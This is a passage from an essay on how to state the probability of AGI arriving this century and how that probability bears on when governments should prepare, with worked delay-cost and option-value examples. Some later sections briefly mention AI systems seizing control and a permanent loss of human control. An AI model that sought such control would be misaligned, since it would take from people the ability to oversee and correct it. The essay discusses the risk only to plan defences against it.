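They openly want to mobilise the public to demand regulation, and their earlier polling had already suggested that jobs and relationships were promising themes. The test was therefore partly a check on a strategy they favoured. That doesn't make the ranking wrong, but it measures which messages people find compelling, which is what a campaigner needs to know. A person can find a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction without knowing how likely either outcome is.

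### The missing probability

Neither experiment varied the probability of AGI. Menon and Zhang gave each group a year without saying how likely AGI was to arrive by then, and Trippenbach and colleagues compared subjects. So neither shows whether people would respond differently to a 20% chance of AGI this century than to an 80% chance, or would hear both as "it might happen".

An experiment on how the public responds to AGI forecasts would keep the definition of AGI and the year the same and change only the probability. One group could read that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2100, another 40% and a third 80%, while a control group read the same description without a probability. The researchers would also need to ask people what they thought the probability meant. Otherwise, if all the groups were equally worried, the researchers couldn't tell whether people had understood the probability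 and didn't care, or hadn't understood it.

The experiments by Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther on risks over longer periods give some reason to expect a weak public response. If their findings hold for AGI, hearing "this century" could make people take the possibility more seriously but make them less sensitive to whether the chance is 20% or 80%.

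## How to state a substantial chance of AGI this century

A useful statement about AGI's arrival specifies the event, its probability by two or three dates, who made the forecast and how much the forecasters disagree. Well-known attempts have left out at least one of these. Stuart Russell's comparison with a message from aliens gives no probability, Holden Karnofsky's 2021 forecast doesn't clearly define the event, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 gives no date. The LEAP figures support a more complete statement: about a one in five chance by 2039, two in five by 2050 and four in five by 2100.

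### A message from aliens

In the slides for his talk *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, asks his audience to imagine an email from a superior alien civilisation. It reads "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30-50 years", and humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply. In an earlier version of the idea, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), which Russell wrote with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, humanity offers to leave the lights on.

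The alien comparison shows that a distant date isn't enough reason to ignore AI, since people would start preparing at once for aliens due in 30 years. But unlike the aliens, AGI may not arrive, and whether it does depends on people, who could slow down or stop building it. The phrase "superior civilisation" also suggests AI far beyond human ability, while most AGI forecasts concern AI that is roughly as good as skilled people.

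Readers can easily mistake the 30 to 50 years for Russell's own forecast. The email also appears in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The review *Russell's Human Compatible* quotes him there as calling the arrival of superintelligent AI "inherently unpredictable" and giving a longer timeline of his own, about eighty years.

Russell's argument doesn't depend on a firm date. In his slides, he concedes that few researchers think superintelligence is imminent, but adds that breakthroughs are very hard to predict. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concludes that a "non-negligible" chance of superintelligence in the medium term is reason enough to start work now.

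The aliens could be equally honest about the odds: "We may visit. There is a two-in-five chance that we'll be there by 2050, and a one-in-five chance that we won't come this century." Few people would ignore that message either. (Russell later told TIME that humanity "returned to the office" in March 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.)

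### Three dates, or none

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* estimated the chance of "transformative AI" at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These figures show the chance of an early arrival, the median and the chance of no arrival this century, which is about one in three. Karnofsky also listed his sources, disclosed that many came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he was co-chief executive in 2021, and admitted that no expert consensus supported his conclusions.

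The weakest part of the statement is how it defines the event. Karnofsky defined transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", and people could argue for years about whether that had happened. Elsewhere he used a much more precise idea, AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, but he left it out of this statement. "More than 10%" is also only a lower limit, so it could mean 11% or 25%.

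It is also unclear how Karnofsky got from his sources to his figures. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* (2022), a critique by volunteers, found his forecast reasonable but asked how much weight he had given each source. The three sources with numerical forecasts put the chance by 2100 at about 70% (a survey of researchers), 80% (Cotra's model) and 20% (Davidson's base rates). Their simple average is 57%, ten points below Karnofsky's figure. He also had other evidence and presumably gave Davidson's method less weight.

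The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids these problems by giving no date for AGI. The report says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at the current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. It illustrates this range with four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated reviewers. Such a group would struggle to agree on one probability, but governments with very different views can all accept a list of plausible paths.

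But a legislator who reads that a plateau and a dramatic acceleration are both plausible can't tell whether one is ten times as likely as the other. The scenarios also stop in 2030, before most forecasters expect AGI. The report is meant to help policymakers with what it calls the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed. Those risks are hard to weigh without some idea of the probabilities. The report gives a few, such as the superforecasters' 8% chance of six years' progress happening in two, but none for AGI.

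### Two articles about one survey

A forecast about AGI needs several sentences, but news outlets have room for only a few words. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) recounts an example from Russell's book. Russell told a World Economic Forum meeting, off the record, that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* had published his remarks with pictures of Terminator robots.

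The 2023 AI Impacts survey received calmer coverage. PYMNTS ran the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The word "could" is unclear here, because the same researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027, so human-level AI "could" arrive by then too. Some readers will take 2047 as the earliest possible date and others as the expected one, when the survey's result was even odds by that year. VentureBeat was much clearer, giving each date with its probability in a single sentence, 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. "A 50% chance by 2047" would fit in a headline too.

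Both articles report the main figures correctly in their text. VentureBeat also includes the assumption that science continues without disruption, and the survey team's warning that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. PYMNTS is less careful. One of its subheadings puts human-level AI "decades" earlier than expected, though the date had moved by 13 years. PYMNTS also attributes the much later date for full automation, 2116, to a lag between technical feasibility and social change. But the survey told respondents to think about feasibility in both questions, and nobody knows why the dates differ so much. Even Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake, describing the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment.

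### Building a statement from the LEAP figures

The shortest version of the LEAP result, "Experts predict AGI by 2050," presents a median as a prediction and leaves out almost everything else.

"Experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050" overstates the panel's estimate, because the panel gave that figure on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. Allowing for the one-in-five chance that it doesn't, the figure is about 40%. Someone quoting the AI Impacts date for HLMI would also need to state its condition, that science continues undisturbed.

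The word "AGI" is also a problem, because readers will take it to mean whatever they already imagine. In plain words, the Forecasting Research Institute defines it as AI on the market that does nearly all desk work better than nine out of ten of the people who do it. A footnote to the institute's article about the result gives a different standard, "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it matters which one a writer copies. A short statement can leave out the limit on running costs and the panel's role in deciding whether AGI exists, since neither is likely to matter as much as the uncertainty in the numbers.

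A probability for one date isn't enough, because 40% by 2050 would fit both a forecaster who expects AGI in the late 2040s and one who thinks it could come at any time. Adding a probability for 2039 shows the chance of an early arrival, and adding one for 2100 shows the chance that AGI won't arrive this century.

Finally, readers need to know who gave the answers, when, and how far they disagreed. The range from 2039 to 2065 doesn't show the disagreement, since it is only the middle expert's own uncertainty. The complete version might read:

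In spring 2026 researchers asked a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists when companies will sell AI that does nearly all desk work better than nine out of ten professionals. The panel's middle answers imply about a one-in-five chance by 2039, two in five by 2050 and four in five by 2100. That leaves one chance in five that it comes later or never. Individual experts disagree widely, and nobody has a track record of forecasting anything like this so far ahead.

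"Imply" matters, because the panel never gave these figures directly, which is also why "two in five" is better than "40.0%".

### A version for a legislator

Legislators often plan around terms of office. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), split the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, by US presidential term. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The LEAP panel gave no figures before 2039, but a constant yearly chance of 1.7% from 2027 would produce its one in five by then and allows a rough comparison:

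| Presidential term | LEAP experts | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 3% | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 6% | 35% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 6% | 13% |
| Later or never | 84% | 24% |

The definitions differ, but Kokotajlo's is if anything the harder to meet, so they can't explain why his early figures are so much higher. A legislator should hear about that disagreement. A US senator elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033, and could be told:

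> There is perhaps a one in ten chance that AI will outperform most professionals at desk work before your term ends, judging by an expert panel surveyed in 2026. The panel's answers imply a one in five chance by 2039 and two in five by 2050. At least one prominent forecaster thinks it is more likely than not during your term.

The senator will probably ask next whether a particular law would change those odds, and the LEAP figures can't be used to answer that. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers underuse forecasts partly for this reason. They recommend asking forecasters how the dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. Until someone asks the LEAP panel such questions, a briefing should at least avoid implying that governments can't affect the date.

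### A version for a general reader

Most people have no reason to remember three probabilities and the make-up of a panel. They may find ages easier to picture than dates:

> Nobody knows when, or whether, AI will do office jobs better than most of the people who do them now. Experts' answers in 2026 suggest about a two-in-five chance that it happens before a child starting school this year turns 30, and a four-in-five chance before she turns 80.

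This version is close to Russell's "within my children's lifetime", with probabilities added. It leaves out 2039 and much of the definition, but a longer article can include them. Using ages might also help readers see 2100 as relevant to them, though nobody has tested this wording.

### Whether to say "this century"

"A substantial chance this century" is true, but it now leaves out the most important part of the forecast, which is how soon AGI might arrive. Someone who hears the phrase could easily picture 2090, but the LEAP experts give a 40% chance of arrival by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. Half of the probability they assign to this century therefore falls in the first third of the years that remain.

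The phrase also hides most of the change in opinion since 2022. Superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2100 has risen only from about 75% to 80%, while their probability of AGI by the middle of the century has roughly doubled.

The definition of a cautious view has also changed. Ord cites an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, who points out that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline meant 10 to 20 years and a "long" one meant no sign of AGI in the next 30, if it came this century at all. Ord's current example of a long timeline comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

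"This century" is still useful for deciding whether AGI deserves any attention. Someone who thinks AGI is science fiction may be surprised that expert panels and superforecasters both consider it likely by 2100, and that claim holds under most definitions of AGI. The phrase is less useful to someone making a decision, who needs the probability for the period the decision covers. A 25-year-old choosing a profession might retire around 2065, and the LEAP figures give about a 60% chance of AGI by then. A school board buying textbooks for the next five years needs the probability for those five years.

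The nearer date should be stated with its own, lower probability. "One chance in five by 2039" is a fair summary of the panel's view, but "AGI by 2039" leaves out the probability. Judging by Menon and Zhang's experiment, an early date doesn't seem to be more persuasive, so there is little to gain from exaggerating.

### False precision

Critics may object that "two in five" looks like a measurement when it is an educated guess. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, for example, Cotra's best guess in her 2020 model was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but she thought anything from about 2% to 45% might be defensible. Sarma and colleagues decline to give a definitive timeline because they think such precision would be misleading.

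A person who says AGI is "possible this century" might mean 2% or 80%, and those would justify very different amounts of effort. It is better to give a rounded number and say how far it might move, since leaving the number out doesn't make the forecast any more certain. For example, correcting the LEAP figures for past forecasting errors raises the chance of AGI by 2050 to between 44% and 50%, so "two in five, perhaps one in two" would be fair.

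### Forecasters with something to sell

Many people reasonably suspect that AI companies predict AGI soon because it attracts investment. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts bring in money and talent, and they describe a case in which a company's role in measuring its own progress was hidden. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed weren't told, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

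Karnofsky compares relying on AI developers for AGI dates to relying on solar energy or oil companies for climate change forecasts. These companies have some relevant knowledge, but forecasting is different from building the product. A public statement should therefore rely on forecasts from people with less at stake and attribute any company's date to that company.

However, a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a forecast wrong. Superforecasters, who don't sell AI, also gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, so the case for a substantial chance doesn't depend on trusting chief executives. This confirmation isn't fully independent, since Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and can make the same mistakes.

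### When an early date passes

Ord worries that *AI 2027* could lose credibility next year. It was meant as an early but plausible scenario, but many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. He writes that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people treat it as a deadline, after which they can complain that the event hasn't happened. Other people who warn about AI could then lose credibility too.

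A statement with probabilities is easier to defend. The LEAP figures give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2039. If it hasn't arrived by then and forecasters have learned nothing else, removing that 20% and rescaling the rest lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 only slightly, from 80% to 75%, while the chance by 2050 falls further, from 40% to 25%. The original 20% estimate would not be wrong just because AGI hadn't arrived.

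By contrast, Dario Amodei wrote in February 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". If it has not arrived by the end of 2030, he will have been wrong about a forecast he considered almost certain.

No single year can prove a wide forecast wrong, so forecasters can commit in advance to what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such signs: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would give forecasters a reason to doubt the later dates long before 2039.

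### Forecasts that speed up the race

A forecast of AGI can also affect when it arrives. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving. The industry then planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* raises a similar concern that confident forecasts of early AGI might lead companies or governments to cut back on safety and rush to be first.

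This is a stronger objection to "AGI by 2028" than to a statement based on LEAP. The leading companies already have their own, earlier dates, and hearing that a panel gives AGI a two-in-five chance by 2050 is unlikely to make them hurry. The critique describes Karnofsky's forecast as more likely to delay AI than to speed it up. Withholding forecasts would also make planning harder for the safety researchers and regulators who use them, while the companies would still have their own.

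The legislator's version is riskier because governments can start races of their own. Describing AGI's arrival as something that may happen to everyone, rather than as a prize for the first country to build it, helps reduce that risk.

### Naming capabilities instead of AGI

Some researchers would drop AGI from such statements. They argue that AI improves unevenly, so a system may write expert-level code and still fail at simple physical reasoning, and no single threshold captures this. Sarma and colleagues reply that the threshold is clear enough if AGI means matching experts at every task. They accept that progress towards it is hard to judge, because a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. They advise tracking several capabilities.

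Ord defends the term "AGI" by comparing it to a cloud that hikers see around the upper part of a mountain. They can't say exactly where the cloud begins, but knowing they will have to walk through it still helps them plan, for example by bringing ropes. The word "cloud" becomes less useful when they are standing in thin mist and arguing about whether they are inside it. Ord thinks AI has reached a similar stage, which would explain why people now disagree about whether AGI already exists.

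Forecasts for the next few years therefore work best when they name a specific capability. "Experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks, four times out of five, by 2030" is also a LEAP forecast, and people will be able to check it soon. A legislator drafting rules on cyberattacks needs forecasts about hacking, however people define AGI. Dihal argues that superintelligence already gets too much attention compared with present harms such as algorithmic injustice. Statements about specific capabilities can cover those harms too.

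For 2050 or 2100, nobody knows which capabilities to list, and the main concern is that AI might become able to do nearly all desk work at once. A forecast about eight-hour software tasks doesn't cover that. If the audience cares mainly about jobs, even a forecast of the broader event needs a second forecast about adoption, because AI could be on sale for years before most employers use it. *My AI Opinions* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that AGI would take less than ten years to spread through society. Someone who accepted that estimate and the LEAP figures, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of widespread use by 2060 at one in five or more.

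## How a probability of arrival bears on when to act

Two people who both give AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 can reasonably disagree about whether to start preparing now. The risk of delaying a preparation depends on how likely AGI is to arrive in the years when a late start would leave the work unfinished. Those years depend on the preparation's lead time, or how long it takes to be ready for use. A preparation that takes twenty years can be urgent even for someone who expects AGI in the 2060s, while one that takes a few months can usually wait.

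### What a delay costs

Suppose a preparation takes L years, and someone is thinking of starting it d years from now instead of today. There are three possibilities:

- AGI arrives within L years. The preparation isn't ready in either case, so the delay loses nothing.
- AGI arrives between L and L + d years from now. The preparation is ready only if it started today.
- AGI arrives later than that. The preparation is ready in either case, so again the delay loses nothing.

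Let F(t) be the probability that AGI arrives within t years, and let B be the loss that the finished preparation would avert. Then

expected cost of delay = [F(L + d) − F(L)] × B

Waiting makes sense only if it saves or teaches something worth more than this.

For example, suppose a government wants to train specialists to inspect advanced AI systems. Training them takes eight years, and the government is considering a five-year delay. If it starts at the end of 2026, the inspectors will be ready at the end of 2034. If it waits, they will be ready at the end of 2039. Assume a 10% chance of AGI by 2034 and a 20% chance by 2039. (The LEAP experts' answers imply the 20%, but the panel gave no figure for 2034.) If the inspectors would avert a loss of 10 units, where a unit could be a billion dollars or any other measure of harm, the delay costs

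(20% − 10%) × 10 = 1 unit

If the programme costs 3 units and the money could earn 4% a year, waiting five years saves about 0.5 units. That is less than 1 unit, so the government should start now.

The result depends on the forecaster's probability curve and the preparation's lead time. The table adds a second forecaster, who also gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 but expects it later than the first, and a second preparation that takes twenty years.

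| | Earlier curve | Later curve |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2034 | 10% | 2% |
| AGI by 2039 | 20% | 5% |
| AGI by 2046 | 33% | 15% |
| AGI by 2051 | 41% | 25% |
| AGI by 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of a five-year delay if L = 8 | 1.0 unit | 0.3 units |
| Cost of a five-year delay if L = 20 | 0.8 units | 1.0 unit |

On the later curve, the government would lose only 0.3 units by delaying the eight-year programme, so it could reasonably wait and collect the interest. But it would lose 1 unit by delaying the twenty-year programme, as much as by delaying the eight-year one on the earlier curve. Someone who gives AGI only a 5% chance of arriving by 2039 can therefore have good reason to start long programmes soon.

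The expected loss from a one-year delay is the chance that AGI arrives in the year the delay leaves uncovered, multiplied by B. The total chance this century doesn't appear in the formula. Thorstad (2023) identifies a related error in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. People estimating the value of preventing human extinction and similar disasters often use the cumulative risk when they should use the risk in each period. Thorstad argues that correcting this and two other mistakes makes the estimates much smaller.

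The median year is also the wrong input for deciding when to start. Ruth, the invented forecaster, has a median of 2045. A planner who treats that year as a deadline would count back eight years and start at the end of 2036. But if Ruth's probability is spread evenly, she gives AGI about a 27% chance of arriving from 2035 to 2044, so the expected loss from this wait is about 2.7 units. The loss would be zero only if she were certain that AGI wouldn't arrive before 2045.

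An eight-year programme can't help if AGI arrives before the end of 2034, however soon it starts. Preparing for that case calls for a quicker measure, even if it is cruder. Suppose one that takes two years would avert 3 units of loss instead of 10. If the 10% chance of arrival by 2034 is spread evenly over the eight years, there is a 7.5% chance that AGI arrives after the crude measure is ready but before the inspectors are. As a stopgap, the measure is therefore worth about 0.2 units (7.5% of 3), and the government should adopt it if it costs less than that.

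In these examples, a preparation is useless until it is complete. If half-trained inspectors are better than none, a delay also does harm when AGI arrives before 2034. If inspectors who finish training after AGI arrives can still help, the delay does less harm.

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and abandon slow work because AGI might arrive first. In his essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord says he once thought there was no time to write another book about the largest risks to humanity, since a book needs about five years to have much effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Work that needs L years keeps a share 1 − F(L) of its value, where F(L) is the probability of arrival within L years. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have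 an effect should stick with it about half the time.

### When waiting is worth it

Waiting can also give people time to find out whether a preparation is worth making. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open until people know more option value, or quasi-option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) helped introduce the idea, using the example of wild land that a developer wants to build on. Leaving the land alone has this extra value because people can still choose to build on it or preserve it later.

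If P and D are the future benefits of preserving and developing the land, then

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. This is the average benefit of choosing after learning the facts, minus the average benefit of choosing without them. It can't be negative, since a person who learns the facts can still make the choice they would have made anyway.

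In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) analyzed a partly hypothetical example about a mountainous part of Mexico where researchers had found a wild perennial relative of maize. They assumed only a 25% chance that preserving the area would produce any benefit. The expected future benefits were $0.76 billion for preservation and $3.11 billion for development, but the option value was still $0.33 billion. A planner who ignored the chance to learn more would develop the land for any immediate gain, while one who took it into account would require an immediate gain of more than $0.33 billion.

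The same reasoning can favour postponing a preparation for AGI. Suppose there is a 40% chance, already allowed for in the 10 units, that by 2031 it will be clear that the inspectors would have trained for the wrong kind of AI. Waiting then saves at least 40% of the programme's 3 units, or 1.2 units. This is more than the 1 unit that waiting costs, so the government should wait.

But governments can usually stop a programme partway through. If the first five years cost 1 unit and the government can cancel the rest, starting now wastes only 0.4 units on average. That is much less than the cost of delay, so the government should start now after all. Slow, cheap early stages are therefore often worth starting at once, while the expensive stages can wait until people know more.

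Fisher and Hanemann's example also assumes that people learn equally fast whether or not they develop the land. Preparing for AGI may be different, because training the first inspectors could be the best way to learn what inspectors need to know. A government that waited would miss the chance to learn this way.

#### When irreversible harm favours an early start

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that irreversibility can be a reason either to wait or to act early. A power company can't recover the money it spends on pollution controls, which favors waiting for better evidence, but some environmental damage can't be undone, which favors acting early. Pindyck describes a "bad-news principle": if pollution turns out to be less harmful than expected, a government can relax its limits, but if it's more harmful, nobody can quickly remove what has built up.

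Some of the harms feared from AGI, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, would be impossible to undo, so learning about them afterwards wouldn't help. Lost lead time can't be recovered either. A government that discovers in 2031 that it needs inspectors by 2034 can't go back and start preparing in 2026.

A planner deciding when to act has to compare the possibility of irreversible harm with unrecoverable costs. The economist Charles Sims notes that in environmental policy, these costs often have a larger effect than irreversible damage.

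Whether to wait also depends on what people could learn by waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the uncertainty. Ord thinks this is roughly true of AGI's date, which will probably stay uncertain until AGI is so close that only hasty responses are possible. Recent forecasts support him, since years of new evidence have moved many dates without making forecasters agree. But people could still learn which preparations work, and that would be useful even if the date remained just as uncertain.

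There is little evidence on how large option values are in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. For AGI, a mistake about the 10 units could similarly matter more than anything people would learn by waiting.

### Dividing effort between early and late dates

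So far, we have assumed that the loss averted is the same whenever AGI arrives, but a year of work may do more good for some arrival dates than for others. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that people can't see distant problems clearly. Someone who spends a decade on a specific AI safety problem may later find that it was the wrong problem, that other researchers would have solved it anyway, or that newer tools have made it easy. He thought specific research done at that time could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

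Other work is more valuable early. Discovering that a field is heading in the wrong direction does more good the sooner it happens, and skills learned early can be used for more years. An hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. Research that has to proceed in stages also needs an early start, though Ord was less sure how much this mattered.

Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade mainly on building up people, money and understanding, based on surveys that put most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. That decade has passed, and his own median for transformative AI is 2038, so the same reasoning now favors direct work much more than it did then.

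#### The case for extra weight on early arrival

If AGI arrives early, only people who are already working on the problem, or who join soon, can help, whereas a later arrival gives many others time to contribute. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, quantifies this. He assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work then raises that chance ten times as much if the total will be 100 years of work as if it will be 1,000.

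Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose median answers were:

- early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival
- present work would be 1.5 times as well suited to early arrival, because people can see nearer problems more clearly
- the problem would receive 10 times as much work in total if AI arrived late.

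Multiplying these gives the value of extra work on early arrival relative to late arrival:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So work on early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

That calculation assumes that present work attracts no future work. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, in which a 1% increase in all the work done so far leads to 1% more work at every later date. The result then depends on how much work people have already done, and no longer on the total amount of future work. The median estimate was that late arrival had received three times as much work as early arrival, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. He expects the truth to be between the two results.

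The individual estimates varied so much that the first calculation gives about 0.1 using the lowest answer to every question and about 150 using the highest. The calculation is stronger evidence that early arrival deserves serious attention than that it deserves three times as much attention as late arrival.

The probabilities have also changed since 2015. On the LEAP experts' figures, arrival within 20 years is now about 0.7 times as likely as arrival 20 to 70 years away. If the other estimates had stayed the same, the two results would rise to about 11 and 2, and both would favour early arrival. But those estimates have probably changed too. Ord believes that professionals working on AI risk already concentrate heavily on early arrival, in which case early arrival is less neglected than it was.

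People may also avoid work on early arrival for a bad reason, which is how it will look if AI doesn't arrive soon. Cotton-Barratt observes that the chance of early arrival will then seem close to zero in hindsight, and twenty years of preparation will seem wasted. That makes it hard to persuade anyone to do the work, even when the chance justifies it.

#### The case for later dates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, makes the case for focusing on later dates. It compares how much good a given effort would do if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. This measure, which the note calls "leverage", excludes the probability of each scenario.

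With more time, people working on AI risk can raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. The note reports that effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Ten years of such growth would multiply its resources by 2.6 to 9.3.

The world could also be in better shape if the technology arrives later. The note estimates that, if people prevent AI systems from seizing control, the future is worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a few people are less likely to end up with most of the power. Reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

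The best arrival date to plan for depends on what a person can offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may do the most good by planning for early arrival. Funders may do more good by planning for arrival around 2035, because organisations can't spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For people who want to improve society after AGI rather than prevent a takeover, the note favours planning for arrival more than ten years away.

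The growth argument depends on how fast everyone else's efforts grow. If one funder's resources and the whole field both grow by 20% a year, Cotton-Barratt's diminishing returns exactly cancel the funder's gain. Waiting benefits only people whose resources grow faster than the field. The estimates about the value of the future are also hard to check, since they depend on judgements such as how much influence authoritarian governments will have in 2045.

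### The chance of arrival and the chance of harm

AGI's arrival isn't itself a loss, so the 10 units in the delay calculation must already include a judgement about harm. Suppose AGI could cause a harm of 100 units, the chance of this is 20% if nobody has prepared, and the preparation would prevent half of it. The loss averted is then

100 × 20% × 50% = 10 units

For someone who puts the chance of harm at 2%, the loss averted is 1 unit, and a five-year delay reduces it by only 0.1 units. Two people who agree on the probability of arrival by every date can therefore still differ tenfold on urgency if they disagree about the chance of harm.

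AI can also do serious harm before AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster said 70%. Both figures are well above the 40% chance of AGI by 2050 that the experts' answers imply. The experts most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure. A government preparing for these dangers should use the probability of the harm in the delay formula, not AGI's arrival date.

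Much larger disasters are less likely. The median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 1% if it is slow.

### Risks that societies already plan for

Societies often prepare for events that are less likely than AGI. US law requires many home buyers to insure against floods if their house is in an area with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. Eurocode 8, the European standard for building in earthquake zones, recommends designing ordinary buildings to survive shaking with a 10% chance of occurring in 50 years. Dutch engineers long designed the sea defences of their most populated coast to withstand water levels expected once in 10,000 years.

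| Event | Yearly chance | Chance over 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| Flood at the edge of the US insurance zone | 1% | 12% |
| Shaking beyond Eurocode 8's usual design level | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Water above the older Dutch design level | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| AGI by 2039, from the LEAP experts' answers | 1.7% | 20% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable, because a flood is a harm and AGI may not be. If there is a 20% chance that AGI would cause serious harm, the yearly chance of that harm is about 0.3%, which is lower than the flood figure but higher than the other two. If the chance of harm is 2%, the yearly chance is also lower than the earthquake figure.

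Engineers also know that dikes work and roughly what they cost, whereas nobody has tested any preparation for AGI against an actual AGI. The comparison shows that a 10% or 20% chance isn't too small to act on, but not that any particular preparation is worthwhile.

Ord compares a politician who picks the most convenient AGI date to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. Experts tell the mayor that there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year, and he carries on as if there won't be one because the experts admit there might not be. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview, lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual as a common mistake. On the LEAP figures, AGI is less urgent than the volcano because its 20% chance is spread over thirteen years. But the mayor's reasoning would be just as bad if he had thirteen years to build shelters and evacuation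 roads.

Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a probability by a large harm, because of cases like Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If the reward is large enough, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet. Most people find this absurd, and they have good reasons. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from one a thousand times smaller, and the stranger can always promise more.

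Neither reason applies to a 10% chance of AGI in the years that matter for a preparation. If the true figure is 5%, the expected loss from delay in the first example is half a unit instead of one, a moderate change. The example also requires only a loss ten times as large as the expected loss from delay, not astronomical stakes.

The objection to relying on tiny probabilities applies more strongly to an individual's decision. AGI may have a 10% chance of arriving in a given period, but one person's career might have only a one-in-a-million chance of changing what happens. Someone who justifies that career by the value of all future generations is therefore still relying on a tiny probability. A government with a large programme, by contrast, can hope to change the outcome substantially.

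## The dispute over planning for early arrival

A government that plans for AGI by 2030 will make different choices from one that plans for 2050, and either plan could be a serious mistake. Some analysts recommend planning for the early date, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than preparing too soon. Critics reply that the same reasoning can justify almost any expense, and that restricting AI now also does harm. The two sides agree on many practical measures, such as hiring people who can test AI systems for the government. They disagree mainly about restrictions on AI developers, and a more precise date for AGI wouldn't settle that.

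### Preparing too much or too little

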